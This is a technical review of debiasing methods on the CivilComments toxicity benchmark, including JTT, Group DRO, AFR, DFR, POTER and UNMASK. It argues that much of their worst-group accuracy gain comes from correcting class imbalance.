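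Class-balanced sampling is meant to produce the same balance, so it should overcorrect too. Its score depended heavily on tuning, and its fifth-best setting did little better than class subsetting. The effect of upsampling also fades during training, so Idrissi and colleagues may have been able to get a milder correction by choosing when to stop. Subsetting can't be adjusted this way. This explanation is a guess, because they do not report which group was the worst.

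In their MultiNLI experiments, the classes are already equal, so class subsetting removes only 309 of 206,175 examples and should perform like ERM. Instead, its five best settings scored between 56.2% and 64.9%, compared with 65.6% to 67.6% for ERM. Something other than balance must have hurt class subsetting, either bad luck in the random search for settings or some detail of the implementation. The same problem may also have lowered its score on CivilComments, so the 51.2% is weak evidence against subsetting, and even weaker evidence against the four-group version.

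### Larger models need suitable class balancing

The choice of class-balancing technique matters more as models grow. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 million to 109 million parameters, with each technique and without balancing. On CivilComments, larger models had a higher WGA only with a suitable technique. Without balancing, WGA stayed flat or fell as models grew. The declines with upsampling and upweighting on CivilComments were the most severe in the study.

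Zhang reports that worst-group accuracy (WGA) on CivilComments rises by up to 12 points between the 29-million-parameter model and the 109-million-parameter model. Most of that gain must come before the models are large enough to fit all the training data, because LaBonte and colleagues report that WGA falls slightly after that point. On Waterbirds and CelebA, WGA kept rising. LaBonte and colleagues do not know why the datasets differ.

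Larger models can memorize repeated or heavily weighted comments more easily, which would explain why upsampling and upweighting become more harmful as models grow. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had found something similar on CelebA, where giving the groups equal weight worked much worse in the largest networks than in the smallest. Training accuracy doesn't reveal this harm, since it rose with model size whichever technique LaBonte and colleagues used.

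On MultiNLI, which BERT never fits completely, the largest model gained up to 40 points over the smallest, with no need for class balancing.

Studies that leave the classes unbalanced can underestimate the benefit of larger models. Pham and colleagues compared pretrained ResNet image models of different sizes without class balancing. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated the experiment with balancing, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds improved much more clearly with model size. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend. The largest model in these comparisons is small by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the same pattern holds for today's language models.

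## Why do some debiasing methods fail when one class is rare?

Debiasing methods usually give extra weight to examples that an ordinary model handles badly. They may find these examples using the errors of a first model, the disagreement between two models, group labels, similarity to a reference set or patterns in the text. On CivilComments, much of the gain comes from cancelling the class prior, the 7.8-to-1 ratio of non-toxic to toxic comments. Methods that leave the prior mostly in place perform about as well as ERM. A method that balances the classes can still fail if it retrains on the wrong comments or on comments the network has already memorized.

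### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues designed Just Train Twice (JTT) for training sets without group labels. It has three steps:

1. Train a first model with ERM for a short time.
2. Collect its error set, the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model on data in which each example from the error set appears $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

Just Train Twice (JTT) is based on the idea that a briefly trained model relies on the easy shortcut, so its errors are mostly examples where the shortcut fails, such as waterbirds on land. On the sixteen groups of CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) from 57.4% to 69.3%. Group DRO reached 69.9%, so JTT achieved 95% of Group DRO's gain.

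The make-up of the error set suggests that most of this gain was class balancing. Liu and colleagues report an enrichment for each group, which is how much more common the group is in the error set than in the training data. It was between 8.48 and 8.58 for all eight toxic groups and below 0.1 for all eight non-toxic ones. Enrichment also equals the share of the group that lands in the error set divided by the share of all training data that does. For toxic comments that mention Christians, the first share was 96.9%, so the error set made up

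$$\frac{0.969}{8.58} \approx 11.3\%$$

of the training data, or about 30,400 comments. The training set has 30,515 toxic comments. The first model had evidently labelled almost everything non-toxic, and its error set was close to a list of the toxic class. Liu and colleagues trained it for two epochs with plain stochastic gradient descent and a very small learning rate, which may be why it had learned so little.

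Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 6, the largest value they tried. Repeating the toxic comments six times reduces the class ratio from 7.8:1 to about 1.3:1, while exact balance would require repeating them 7.8 times. They also note that balancing the labels alone does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset.

The errors separated the groups within the rare class better on the image datasets than on CivilComments. In Waterbirds, the enrichment was 15.9 for waterbirds on land and 2.4 for waterbirds on water, a ratio of 6.6. The ratio was 1.9 between blond men and blond women in CelebA, and at most 1.01 among the toxic groups of CivilComments.

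Even on Waterbirds, part of JTT's gain came from class balancing. When Liu and colleagues removed waterbirds on water from the error set, WGA fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, even though the background in these images matches the bird. The mix of groups in the error set mattered far more than the particular images, since replacing every image with a random one from the same group lowered WGA by only 0.7 points.

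JTT can also fail if the first model trains for too long. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) left JTT out of its CivilComments experiments because the ERM model misclassified only about 3% of the comments. Even if all of the misclassified comments had been toxic, the error set would have covered only about a quarter of the toxic class.

### Loss-based methods that leave the class prior in place

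Liu and colleagues also tested two related methods that barely improved on ERM's 57.4%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR DRO) reached 60.5% and Learning from Failure (LfF) 58.8%. The settings they selected through a search on CivilComments help explain why.

CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. The search yielded $\alpha = 0.5$. Even if the higher-loss half of the data contained every toxic comment, non-toxic comments would still outnumber toxic ones in that half by 3.4 to 1.

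LfF trains two models side by side. The first has a loss that favours easy examples,

$$\frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct class. The second model then weights each example by $\ell_1/(\ell_1 + \ell_2)$, where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the ordinary losses of the two models on it. Examples that are hard for the first model but not for the second therefore count more. For CivilComments, the search chose $q = 0.00001$. As $q$ approaches zero, the special loss becomes $-\ln p$, which is the ordinary loss. The two models then learn almost the same thing, every weight stays near one half, and the second model is close to plain ERM. Toxic comments gain almost no influence.

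### Choosing examples for the last layer

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which LaBonte and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper, uses errors or disagreement to pick a small part of the held-out data. It starts from a trained network, selects the $n$ held-out examples with the highest cost and continues training the last layer on them. The cost takes one of two forms:

- *Misclassification* uses the loss of the finished network, or of a copy stopped early in training.
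- *Disagreement* uses the difference between the finished network's predictions and those of a second version, either the early-stopped copy or the same network with some units of its last layer switched off at random (dropout).

As a baseline, LaBonte and colleagues also selected examples at random. All versions finetune with balanced classes, so they differ mainly in which comments they use. The table gives WGA, on four groups for CivilComments, and the accuracy of the finetuned model on the selected comments:

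| Selection | CivilComments | CelebA | MultiNLI | Accuracy on selected comments (CivilComments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.5 | 80.2 | 65.0 | 91.1 |
| Misclassification | 62.7 | 83.0 | 72.2 | 0.4 |
| Misclassification, early-stopped | 65.8 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 1.1 |
| Disagreement, dropout | 69.9 | 85.7 | 68.7 | 50.9 |
| Disagreement, early-stopped | 79.1 | 83.9 | 70.7 | 58.1 |

Selecting errors beat random selection by seven to eight points on MultiNLI, where the classes are equal in size and one group is very small, but did 15 to 18 points worse than random selection on CivilComments.

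One reason is that the worst group's accuracy on CivilComments falls during ordinary training, whereas JTT and similar methods rely on it starting low and improving later. If an early-stopped model is better on that group than the finished one, its errors are a poor guide to which examples the finished model will get wrong.

Another reason is that high-loss comments tend to be unusually hard or mislabelled. When a network's confident prediction differs from the majority-vote label, the label may be wrong. The selected errors contained a higher share of worst-group comments than the held-out data as a whole, but this was not enough to raise WGA.

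The accuracy of 0.4% on the selected errors is more likely to come from model selection than from a limit of the last layer. LaBonte and colleagues chose the settings with the highest WGA on validation data, which would favour settings that hardly changed the last layer. The final WGA of 62.7% is indeed about what the network has without finetuning (60.2% or 63.8%, depending on whether its first training was class-balanced). LaBonte and colleagues conclude instead that the last layer cannot fit such examples unless the features change. That cannot be right with only two classes, because reversing the sign of the last layer would correct every wrong answer, although it would also get nearly all other comments wrong.

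Disagreement has a clearer justification. In a simplified model, LaBonte and colleagues write the output of both networks as a weighted sum of a core feature $\phi_c$, a spurious feature $\phi_s$ and irrelevant features. They assume that the weights on the core and spurious features have the same total in both networks. If the finished network puts $\delta$ more weight on the spurious feature, it must put $\delta$ less on the core one, and the outputs differ by

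$$\delta\,\big(\phi_s(x) - \phi_c(x)\big)$$

The networks disagree more on minority examples, whichever one relies more on the shortcut. The two features have opposite signs on these examples, so their effects on the disagreement add up, whereas on majority examples they have the same sign and their effects partly cancel.

This argument concerns imbalance within the classes, which is small in the four-group version. Once the classes were balanced there, no method of choosing comments beat random selection. Disagreement and random selection differed by 1.4 points, less than either method's standard deviation. Random selection with balanced classes also matched class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set (80.4%).

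### Automatic feature reweighting

A softer use of errors keeps every held-out comment and only changes its weight. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training set and then retrain its last layer on the other 20%. Their method, AFR, gives example $i$ the weight

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_j}}$$

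Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the first network gives to the correct class, and $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of retraining examples in class $y$. The setting $\gamma$ controls how much extra weight goes to badly predicted examples. A penalty also keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

With $\gamma = 0$, the exponentials equal 1. If $n_y$ is the number of examples in class $y$, the denominator becomes $\sum_y n_y \cdot \frac{1}{n_y}$, which is the number of classes. For two classes this leaves

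$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{2\,n_{y_i}}$$

so each class has exactly half of the total weight. AFR without its error signal is class-balanced last-layer retraining.

With a positive $\gamma$, the classes are no longer balanced. The weight of a class is proportional to the average of $e^{-\gamma \hat{p}}$ within it, which is higher for the rare class because an ERM network makes more errors there. Suppose the network misses 40% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 3% of the others, with $\hat{p} = 0.95$ when it is right and 0.05 when it is wrong. The toxic class then has 60% of the weight at $\gamma = 1$ and 88% at $\gamma = 4$. In effect, the method corrects for the rarity of toxic comments twice, once through $\beta_y$ and once through the errors that this rarity causes. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues found that $\gamma = 4.4$ brought the four groups close to equal weight. On CivilComments, a value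 that high could easily produce too many false alarms.

LaBonte and colleagues say that class-balanced retraining achieves similar results to AFR and doesn't need group labels in the validation set, because it has nothing to tune.

### Group DRO

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced, uses group labels directly. It minimizes the highest average loss of any group:

$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

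Each group's loss is averaged over the comments in that group, so the number of toxic comments no longer matters. Every group belongs to a single class, so no separate class weight is needed. A model that missed most toxic comments would have a high loss on a toxic group, and training would concentrate on that group until the loss fell.

This works only because the groups are defined partly by class. If the groups were just "mentions an identity" and "mentions no identity", non-toxic comments would still outnumber toxic ones by five to one in the first group and by almost twelve to one in the second.

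The choice of attribute seems to matter much less. Switching the attribute between mentions of any identity and only mentions of Black people changed WGA by 0.3 points, as one would expect if most of Group DRO's benefit on CivilComments came from the class part of the group label.

Group DRO can still fail when a network fits its training data. The average loss weights each group's loss by the group's share of the data, $n_g/n$, so no group's loss can exceed $n/n_g$ times the average. For the smallest of the four groups in CivilComments, that factor is 21, so an average training loss of 0.001 means a loss of at most 0.021 for that group. Once ordinary training has driven the average to zero, every group's loss is also zero, and Group DRO has nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needed early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on large weights, and that it then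 raised WGA by 10 to 40 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI.

### POTER and label noise

In October 2026, Jo and colleagues proposed a method that avoids errors and losses altogether, because mislabelled examples also have high losses. Their method, POTER, builds on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. For CivilComments it works as follows:

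1. Take a reference set from the validation data, made up of non-toxic comments that mention an identity and toxic comments that don't. These are the smaller groups within each class.
2. Within each class, compute how to move the training comments onto the reference comments most cheaply, where cost is the squared distance between their features in a pretrained BERT.
3. Give each training comment a weight $e^{-f_i/\tau}$. The potential $f_i$ measures how much the total cost would rise if the comment counted for more, and $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are.
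4. Rescale the weights so that both classes have the same total, then train one model with them.

POTER's last step cancels the class prior whatever the transport weights are. The method had a worst-group accuracy of 71.0% on the sixteen groups, even though the toxic comments in its reference set mention no identity and the comments in all sixteen groups do. Class balancing may therefore account for much of the result.

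Jo and colleagues also flipped some training labels at random to test how robust each method is to label noise. When they flipped 30%, AFR's WGA fell from 88.3% to 52.9% on Waterbirds and from 80.9% to 58.8% on CelebA. On CivilComments, AFR's WGA fell only from 66.2% to 63.3%, while Group DRO's fell from 69.0% to 50.1% and POTER's from 71.0% to 63.1%.

They attribute AFR's resistance on CivilComments to class balancing. With noisy labels, a large $\gamma$ gives weight to mislabelled comments and lowers validation scores, so tuning favours a small one. The weights then depend mostly on the class factor $\beta_y$, which they argue is enough because toxic comments are rarer than non-toxic ones for every identity. They did not test this by removing the class factor.

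There is also a theoretical reason to expect class balancing to survive this kind of noise. Let $\eta$ be the share of flipped labels, $\pi$ the true share of toxic comments and $P(T \mid x)$ the true probability that comment $x$ is toxic. Flipping changes both quantities in the same way:

$$\tilde{P}(T \mid x) = \eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,P(T \mid x), \qquad \tilde{\pi} = \eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,\pi$$

A class-balanced classifier flags a comment when its probability of toxicity exceeds the overall share of toxic comments. As long as the label-flip rate $\eta$ is below one half, $\tilde{P}(T \mid x) > \tilde{\pi}$ holds exactly when $P(T \mid x) > \pi$, so the noise does not change which comments are flagged. This assumes the classifier's probabilities are accurate, which they won't be if the network memorizes flipped labels.

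Group DRO has no such protection. With 30% of labels flipped, about 77% of the comments labelled toxic are harmless. The loss on these mislabelled comments stays high, and Group DRO keeps adding weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

### A class-ratio test on frozen image models

Few papers on spurious correlations vary the class ratio on purpose. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) does so for a method that leaves a pretrained image model such as CLIP unchanged and learns a linear map of its features. The experiments use UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars with two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

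The method finds pairs of images from different classes that the frozen model places very close together. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs share at least one shortcut. The map pushes these pairs apart and pulls together images of the same class that are far from each other. A linear classifier on the mapped features predicts the class.

Mertia and colleagues resampled the training images to class ratios of 70:30 and 90:10 without changing the strength of the shortcuts. Among the groups in which both shortcuts mislead, the lowest accuracy was 83.9% with equal classes, 80.7% at 70:30 and 80.6% at 90:10. Without the map, it was 38.7% with equal classes, the only ratio they tested without it.

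The method thus still worked at a ratio slightly more extreme than that of CivilComments, but it corrects the class prior in two places. The linear classifier uses balanced class weights. The pairs are also balanced, because each pair pushed apart has one image from each class and the method caps same-class pairs at the same number for each class. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the map would perform without class balancing. The results also come from single runs, and the group seems to be tiny, since the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/62. A drop of three points would be two images.

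### Shortcuts other than identity mentions

The benchmark's groups cover only one kind of shortcut, the mention of an identity. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, searches for others automatically. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any comment. Statistical tests select the patterns associated with a label. A second language model edits comments to remove a pattern, and the pattern counts as a shortcut if the classifier's prediction shifts.

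On CivilComments, the search found ten patterns. Six contain identity terms and together cover all eight identities except male and female. Three are unrelated to identity: derogatory language, interjections, and frequent use of "you" and similar pronouns. Derogatory language is probably not a spurious attribute, since the raters' definition of toxicity includes rude and disrespectful comments.

To remove the shortcuts, Ravuru and Srivastava split the data by each pattern and class, cut the resulting groups to equal size and retrain the last layer on them, as in DFR. This raised BERT's worst-group accuracy across sixteen groups from 59.0% to 71.8%. Making the groups equal in size also balances the classes, so even using an irrelevant pattern would remove the class imbalance. They list class imbalance among the things UNMASK cannot discover, but their retraining step corrects it.

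One of their comparisons hints at how much class balancing matters. When they built the groups from the ten single words most strongly associated with a label, all ten were insults and none named an identity. Worst-group accuracy still rose to 64.8%, a gain 45% as large as the one from UNMASK's patterns. This result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, and it may understate the effect of class balancing because balancing on insults teaches the last layer to ignore words that are good evidence of toxicity. A run with balanced classes and no patterns would have settled the question, but the comparison doesn't include one.

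Another result shows that weakening the link between identity and toxicity can lower WGA. Ravuru and Srivastava also used UNMASK's patterns in a product of experts, a method in which a small model learns what the shortcuts can predict and the main model learns the rest. With these patterns, this model was more accurate on all eight non-toxic groups and less accurate on all eight toxic ones than with the insult words. Its WGA was 3.4 points lower, at 66.0%.

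### Recent scores on sixteen groups

The table shows the scores that Jo and colleagues collected, mostly from the papers that introduced each method. The last row shows Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK result. "Unclear" means that Jo and colleagues' short description of the method does not settle the question.

| Method | What guides it | Cancels the class prior? | Average accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
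| ERM | Nothing | No | 92.1 | 58.6 |
| DFR on training data | Group labels | Hardly, despite balanced data | 92.0 | 58.0 |
| Group DRO | Group labels | Yes | 89.9 | 69.0 |
| PDE | Group labels, starting from a balanced subset | At first | 86.3 | 71.5 |
| LISA | Group labels, used to blend pairs of examples | Unclear | 89.2 | 72.6 |
| JTT | Errors of a first model | Nearly | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| AFR | Low probability of the correct class | Yes | 89.8 | 68.7 |
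| CnC | Contrasts between a first model's predictions | Unclear | 81.7 | 68.9 |
| SSA | Predicted attributes, then Group DRO | Yes | 88.2 | 69.9 |
| GIC | Inferred attributes, then Group DRO | Yes | 90.0 | 72.5 |
| LEIA | Directions in which errors concentrate | Unclear | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| POTER | Similarity to a reference set | Yes | 89.9 | 71.0 |
| DFR with UNMASK groups | Patterns in the text | Yes | 91.0 | 71.8 |

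All the methods except ERM and DFR on training data are within about four points of one another. In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues reached 67.5% with class-balanced sampling and 72.0% with group-balanced sampling, probably on the same groups. The best of the newer methods is less than a point above 72.0%.

The gap between those two older scores shows that there is still room for improvement after the classes are balanced. The counts that Jo and colleagues publish suggest that the remaining problem is the difference in class ratios between groups. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by 9.9 to 1 among comments that mention Christians, but only by 2.2 to 1 among those that mention Black people. After class balancing, non-toxic comments about Christians still outweigh toxic ones by 1.3 to 1, while toxic comments about Black people outweigh non-toxic ones by 3.6 to 1.

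The ERM model of Liu and colleagues had already learned these differences. It correctly classified 96.3% of non-toxic comments that mention Christians but only 74.6% of those that mention Black people. A single weight for the whole toxic class cannot correct both groups, so a method that uses or infers the separate identities could do better.

### Why DFR scores only 58.0%

DFR uses group labels and balances the groups, yet it does no better than ERM in the table, probably because of the data used for retraining. Jo and colleagues list a variant that refits the last layer on a balanced part of the training set, which the network has already learned from, instead of on held-out data.

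Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), who introduced DFR in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, warn against this. They found that held-out data gave significantly better results across several benchmarks. Ravuru and Srivastava quote that paper's worst-group accuracy of 70.1% on CivilComments for DFR with hand-labelled groups, which is 12 points above the figure in the table.

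On the four-group version of CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues found that class-balanced retraining on the original training data raised worst-group accuracy only from 60.2% to 61.9%. When they held out part of the training set and retrained on that part, worst-group accuracy was 77.9%.

Memorization would explain this. A network that has memorized its training comments separates the toxic ones from the rest in its features, including comments it would have misclassified if they were new. The original last layer already classifies these comments correctly, so a new one trained on a balanced set of them would differ little from it. The average accuracy in the table supports this explanation. A last layer that had adapted to balanced groups would flag more comments as toxic and lose a few points of average accuracy, but DFR on training data averages 92.0%, almost the same as ERM.

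Memorization may not be the full explanation, because the same variant works well on Waterbirds, where Jo and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 62.6% for ERM. The 58.0% on CivilComments is weak evidence against group balancing, because the balanced comments barely changed the model.

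## How does the balance of the retraining set change the result?

Refitting a network's last layer raises worst-group accuracy (WGA) when the retraining set is better balanced than the original training data. On CivilComments, most of the possible improvement in balance comes from equalizing the classes. Researchers arrived at this explanation after finding that retraining helped a great deal even though both sets had the same mix of groups, a result that seemed to contradict it.

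### The 95/5 split

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues asked how best to use a fixed training set. They first trained the whole network on all of it with class-balanced upsampling. They then split the set at random, trained a network on 95% of it in the same way, and refitted the last layer on the other 5%, again with balanced classes. For CivilComments, the smaller part has about 13,450 comments, of which about 1,500 are toxic. They tuned no settings, so neither procedure used group labels at any point. They also repeated the comparison with half of the validation set added to the data:

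| Data and procedure | CivilComments | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, whole network | 60.2 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 67.4 |
| Training set, 95/5 split | 80.7 | 74.1 | 72.4 | 64.4 |
| With validation data, whole network | 61.4 | 67.2 | 81.9 | 69.2 |
| With validation data, 95/5 split | 80.8 | 71.3 | 83.1 | 65.6 |

LaBonte and colleagues reported a largest gain of 17 points in worst-group accuracy. One of their tables gives a gain of 20.5 points for CivilComments, but another lists 77.9% for the retrained model, which is a gain of 17.7 points. They called the result a "free lunch" because it needs no extra data or labels. They could not explain it, since a random split leaves both parts with the same group imbalance.

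Splitting the data did not help on every dataset. It made no difference on Waterbirds when the researchers used only the training set, and it lowered worst-group accuracy (WGA) on MultiNLI. They suggest that holding out 5% of the data hurts MultiNLI because the network needs all the data it can get, but that is probably not the main reason. WGA was still only 64.7% when they trained on the full training set and refitted the last layer on half of the validation set, which holds out no training data from the first stage.

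### The first hypothesis: collapsed features and wide margins

Hill and colleagues set out to explain the free lunch in 2025. Their first hypothesis started from neural collapse, a phenomenon in which long training moves the features of all examples in a class towards a single point, the class mean. It had three steps:

1. During training, the features of each class collapse to their mean. The larger group in each class dominates that mean, so the boundary between the classes suits the larger groups.
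2. The features of held-out examples do not collapse, because the network has not trained on them.
3. Refitting the last layer on these spread-out features leads towards the maximum-margin classifier, which has the best WGA under some of the conditions that Chaudhuri and colleagues studied.

If this were right, new data could help even with the same mix of groups. To test it, Hill and colleagues measured how far the features had collapsed. For two classes, their measure simplifies to

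$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{2\sigma^2}{D^2}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the class means and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the features around their own class mean, along the line that joins the two means. Complete collapse would bring it to zero.

The measure of collapse did not approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. It fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. In an earlier workshop version with smaller networks, Hill and colleagues saw partial collapse on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but none on CivilComments.

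These measurements are rough. The CivilComments features have 168,960 numbers per comment, which is 220 times 768, so they probably cover 220 word positions. The last layer receives only 768 of those numbers, which could collapse while the rest stayed spread out. To save memory, the researchers also estimated the measure from only three random vectors. With two classes, such an estimate has a standard deviation of at least 82% of the true value. This much noise would not hide a fall of several orders of magnitude, but it makes the comparison between training and held-out features imprecise.

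The third step of the hypothesis was no better supported. Hill and colleagues compared each group's smallest margin in the held-out set with its test accuracy, and on CivilComments the correlations were between −0.14 and 0.06. This test is weak because they counted only correctly classified comments. In a group of thousands, some of these will lie almost on the boundary with any classifier, so the smallest margin is always close to zero. Training speed is better evidence. The refitted last layer had still not reached the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps, so that solution is unlikely to explain why ordinary retraining works.

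### Varying the group ratio

Their second hypothesis was that retraining helps because the retraining set is better balanced. They tested it by controlling the group ratio $r$, the size of the smaller group in each class divided by the size of the larger one. They discarded examples to set $r$ to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for the training set and the retraining set. When the retraining set has a ratio of 1, it is group-balanced and the method is DFR. The classes were always equal in size, and the amount of data in each stage stayed the same. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks (ERM) on both sets together.

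Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the retraining set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and it lowered WGA when the ratio was lower. Retraining at a given ratio gave about the same WGA as training the whole network at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments, so training in two stages seems to have no debiasing effect of its own.

Hill and colleagues also report how strongly WGA after retraining correlates with the WGA of ERM. The coefficients range from 0.995 to 0.999 on CivilComments, 0.90 to 0.96 on Waterbirds, 0.74 to 0.87 on MultiNLI, and 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA. The workshop version reported a coefficient above 0.99 for CelebA also.

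The correlation coefficients support the hypothesis less than they appear to. Each one is for a single retraining ratio, so it seems to compare scores across the five training ratios. If so, a high coefficient means that worst-group accuracy after retraining still rises and falls with the balance of the original training data. There would be no correlation if only the retraining set mattered. A correlation also doesn't show how large the changes are. The direct comparison, in which retraining helped or hurt depending on which set had the higher ratio, is better evidence.

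Most of the tested ratios are far from those in the real CivilComments dataset, where $r$ is 0.61 for non-toxic comments and 0.72 for toxic ones. When both classes have ratio $r$, the odds ratio between identity mentions and toxicity is $1/r^2$, which is 400 at $r = 0.05$. In the real data, the odds ratio is 2.3. The experiment shows that severe imbalance within the classes would matter on CivilComments, but the actual dataset is already close to the balanced end of the tested range.

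The 2023 experiment removed most of the worst group from the retraining set, and its result suggests that moderate imbalance in that set has little effect. But the experiment varied only one of the four groups, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Where the free lunch came from

Hill and colleagues conclude that the "free lunch" from retraining was mostly due to a poor baseline. When they balanced the classes in neither stage, retraining did not improve on ERM on any dataset, and WGA either fell or stayed within one standard deviation. The 2023 whole-network baseline used class-balanced upsampling, which can collapse during long training. On CivilComments, that baseline did worse than ERM without any balancing.

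Other ways of balancing the classes give a much stronger baseline. Whole networks reached 77.6% with mixture balancing and 78.9% with early stopping. The 95/5 split scores only two or three points higher, and that difference is uncertain because the scores come from separate experiments.

The explanation is different for Waterbirds. Its validation set, unlike its training set, is evenly split by background within each class. In the 2023 experiments, retraining on half of that validation set gave a WGA about 20 points higher than retraining with the 95/5 split of the training set, which brought no gain.

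Hill and colleagues describe class-balanced retraining and AFR, which gives extra weight to badly predicted examples, as "implicit group-balancing". Both can bring the groups closer to equal weight without group labels.

Class balancing does not change the group ratio within each class. The group-ratio experiment kept the classes equal throughout, so it cannot show why class balancing works on CivilComments. The relevant evidence is the comparison of retraining with and without class balancing. For class-balanced retraining on this dataset, "implicit group-balancing" mostly means correcting class imbalance.

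Besides being balanced, the retraining set should contain comments that are new to the network, as the low score of DFR on training data suggested.

The choice of comments also affects the result. In LaBonte and colleagues' selection experiments, random selection did as well as selection by disagreement with an early-stopped network, although the worst group made up only around 7% of the random set before class balancing and 24% of the disagreement set, close to the 25% of a group-balanced set. Selecting the comments with the highest loss, 51% of which came from the worst group, did far worse than either.

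### Repairing a badly balanced network

Retraining is still useful when the first stage produces a poor network. Hill and colleagues trained networks in four ways (without class balancing, and with subsetting, upsampling or upweighting), then refitted the last layer of each network in all four ways. Class-balanced retraining could bring a poor network up to the level of the best class-balanced one. On CelebA, for example, the upweighted network had a very low WGA, but after retraining it came within one standard deviation of the network trained with subsetting. Researchers therefore do not need to find the right balancing technique for the whole network, which can take a lot of tuning.

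Retraining did better than this in two cases on CivilComments. An upsampled network refitted with subsetting and an upweighted network refitted with upsampling both exceeded every whole-network result by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular comments in the retraining set may be responsible. Chance could also explain it, since they tested twelve class-balanced combinations on this dataset with only three runs each. In the workshop version, the best whole network had nearly the same WGA as the best retrained one on all four datasets.

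Both exceptions started from networks trained with techniques that tend to collapse. Class-balanced training may therefore improve the features slightly even when it harms the last layer. The 2023 retraining results show a difference in the same direction, but it was within the noise.

### Are equal groups the best target?

Giving every group equal weight minimizes the average of the groups' losses, whereas WGA depends only on the worst group. These goals can conflict when some groups are harder than others. Suppose toxic and non-toxic scores are centred on 1 and −1, as in the earlier worked example, but toxic scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. With equal weights, the best cut-off correctly classifies 79.4% of toxic comments and 84.6% of non-toxic ones. Giving toxic comments 1.2 times the weight of non-toxic ones moves the cut-off so that both accuracies are 81.8%, which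 raises the lower accuracy by 2.4 points.

MultiNLI may be a real example. Its worst-group accuracy fell in the group-ratio experiment as the groups approached equal size. Yet DFR, which uses equal groups, had improved on class-balanced retraining by six points on MultiNLI. The two results are compatible if the best ratio lies between 1 and the natural ratio, which is only 0.02 to 0.03 in two of the three classes.

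Hill and colleagues explain the fall by citing Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, who learned a weight for each retraining example instead of fixing the weights in advance. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the network on 90% of the training set and keep the other 10% for retraining.
2. Fit the last layer on the retraining examples with their current weights.
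3. Measure the loss of each group on a target set, which is half of the validation set with group labels.
4. Change the weights to reduce the loss of the groups that do badly, then return to step 2.

The fourth step uses influence functions, which estimate how the target loss $L$ would change if example $i$ had slightly more weight:

$$\frac{dL}{dw_i} = -\nabla L^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of that example's loss, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the target loss, and $H$ describes the curvature of the weighted training loss. If the result is negative, more weight on the example would help. Qiao and colleagues also tested a simpler version without $H$. These are their WGA results, with sixteen groups for CivilComments:

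| Method | CivilComments | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 70.1 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 74.7 |
| Learned weights, without $H$ | 68.9 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 74.7 |
| Learned weights | 71.7 | 87.0 | 92.9 | 78.5 |

The learned weights generally favoured the smaller groups, but the total weight still differed between groups. Qiao and colleagues conclude that the better models are not necessarily trained on equally weighted groups. Hill and colleagues cite them for a stronger claim, that MultiNLI needs more weight on its larger groups.

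The gain over DFR could also have other causes. DFR retrains on validation data, while the new method retrains on part of the training set and uses the validation data only to set the weights. The weights also vary within groups. When Qiao and colleagues added wrong labels to the retraining data, mislabelled examples from the small groups of Waterbirds got weights close to zero. On CivilComments, where raters often disagree, the method may likewise be giving doubtful labels less weight. Replacing each learned weight with the average for its group would show whether the group totals matter, but Qiao and colleagues do not report this test.

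The CivilComments results give little evidence that retraining on unequal groups is better. The gain in worst-group accuracy over DFR is 1.6 points, and Idrissi and colleagues had reached 72.0% with group-balanced sampling of the whole training set.

Equal weights also make the result depend heavily on a few examples when a group is small. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, argue that the usual weighting rules don't account for this. They treat the choice of weights as a trade-off between bias and variance, and report that optimizing the weights together with the model significantly improves last-layer retraining.

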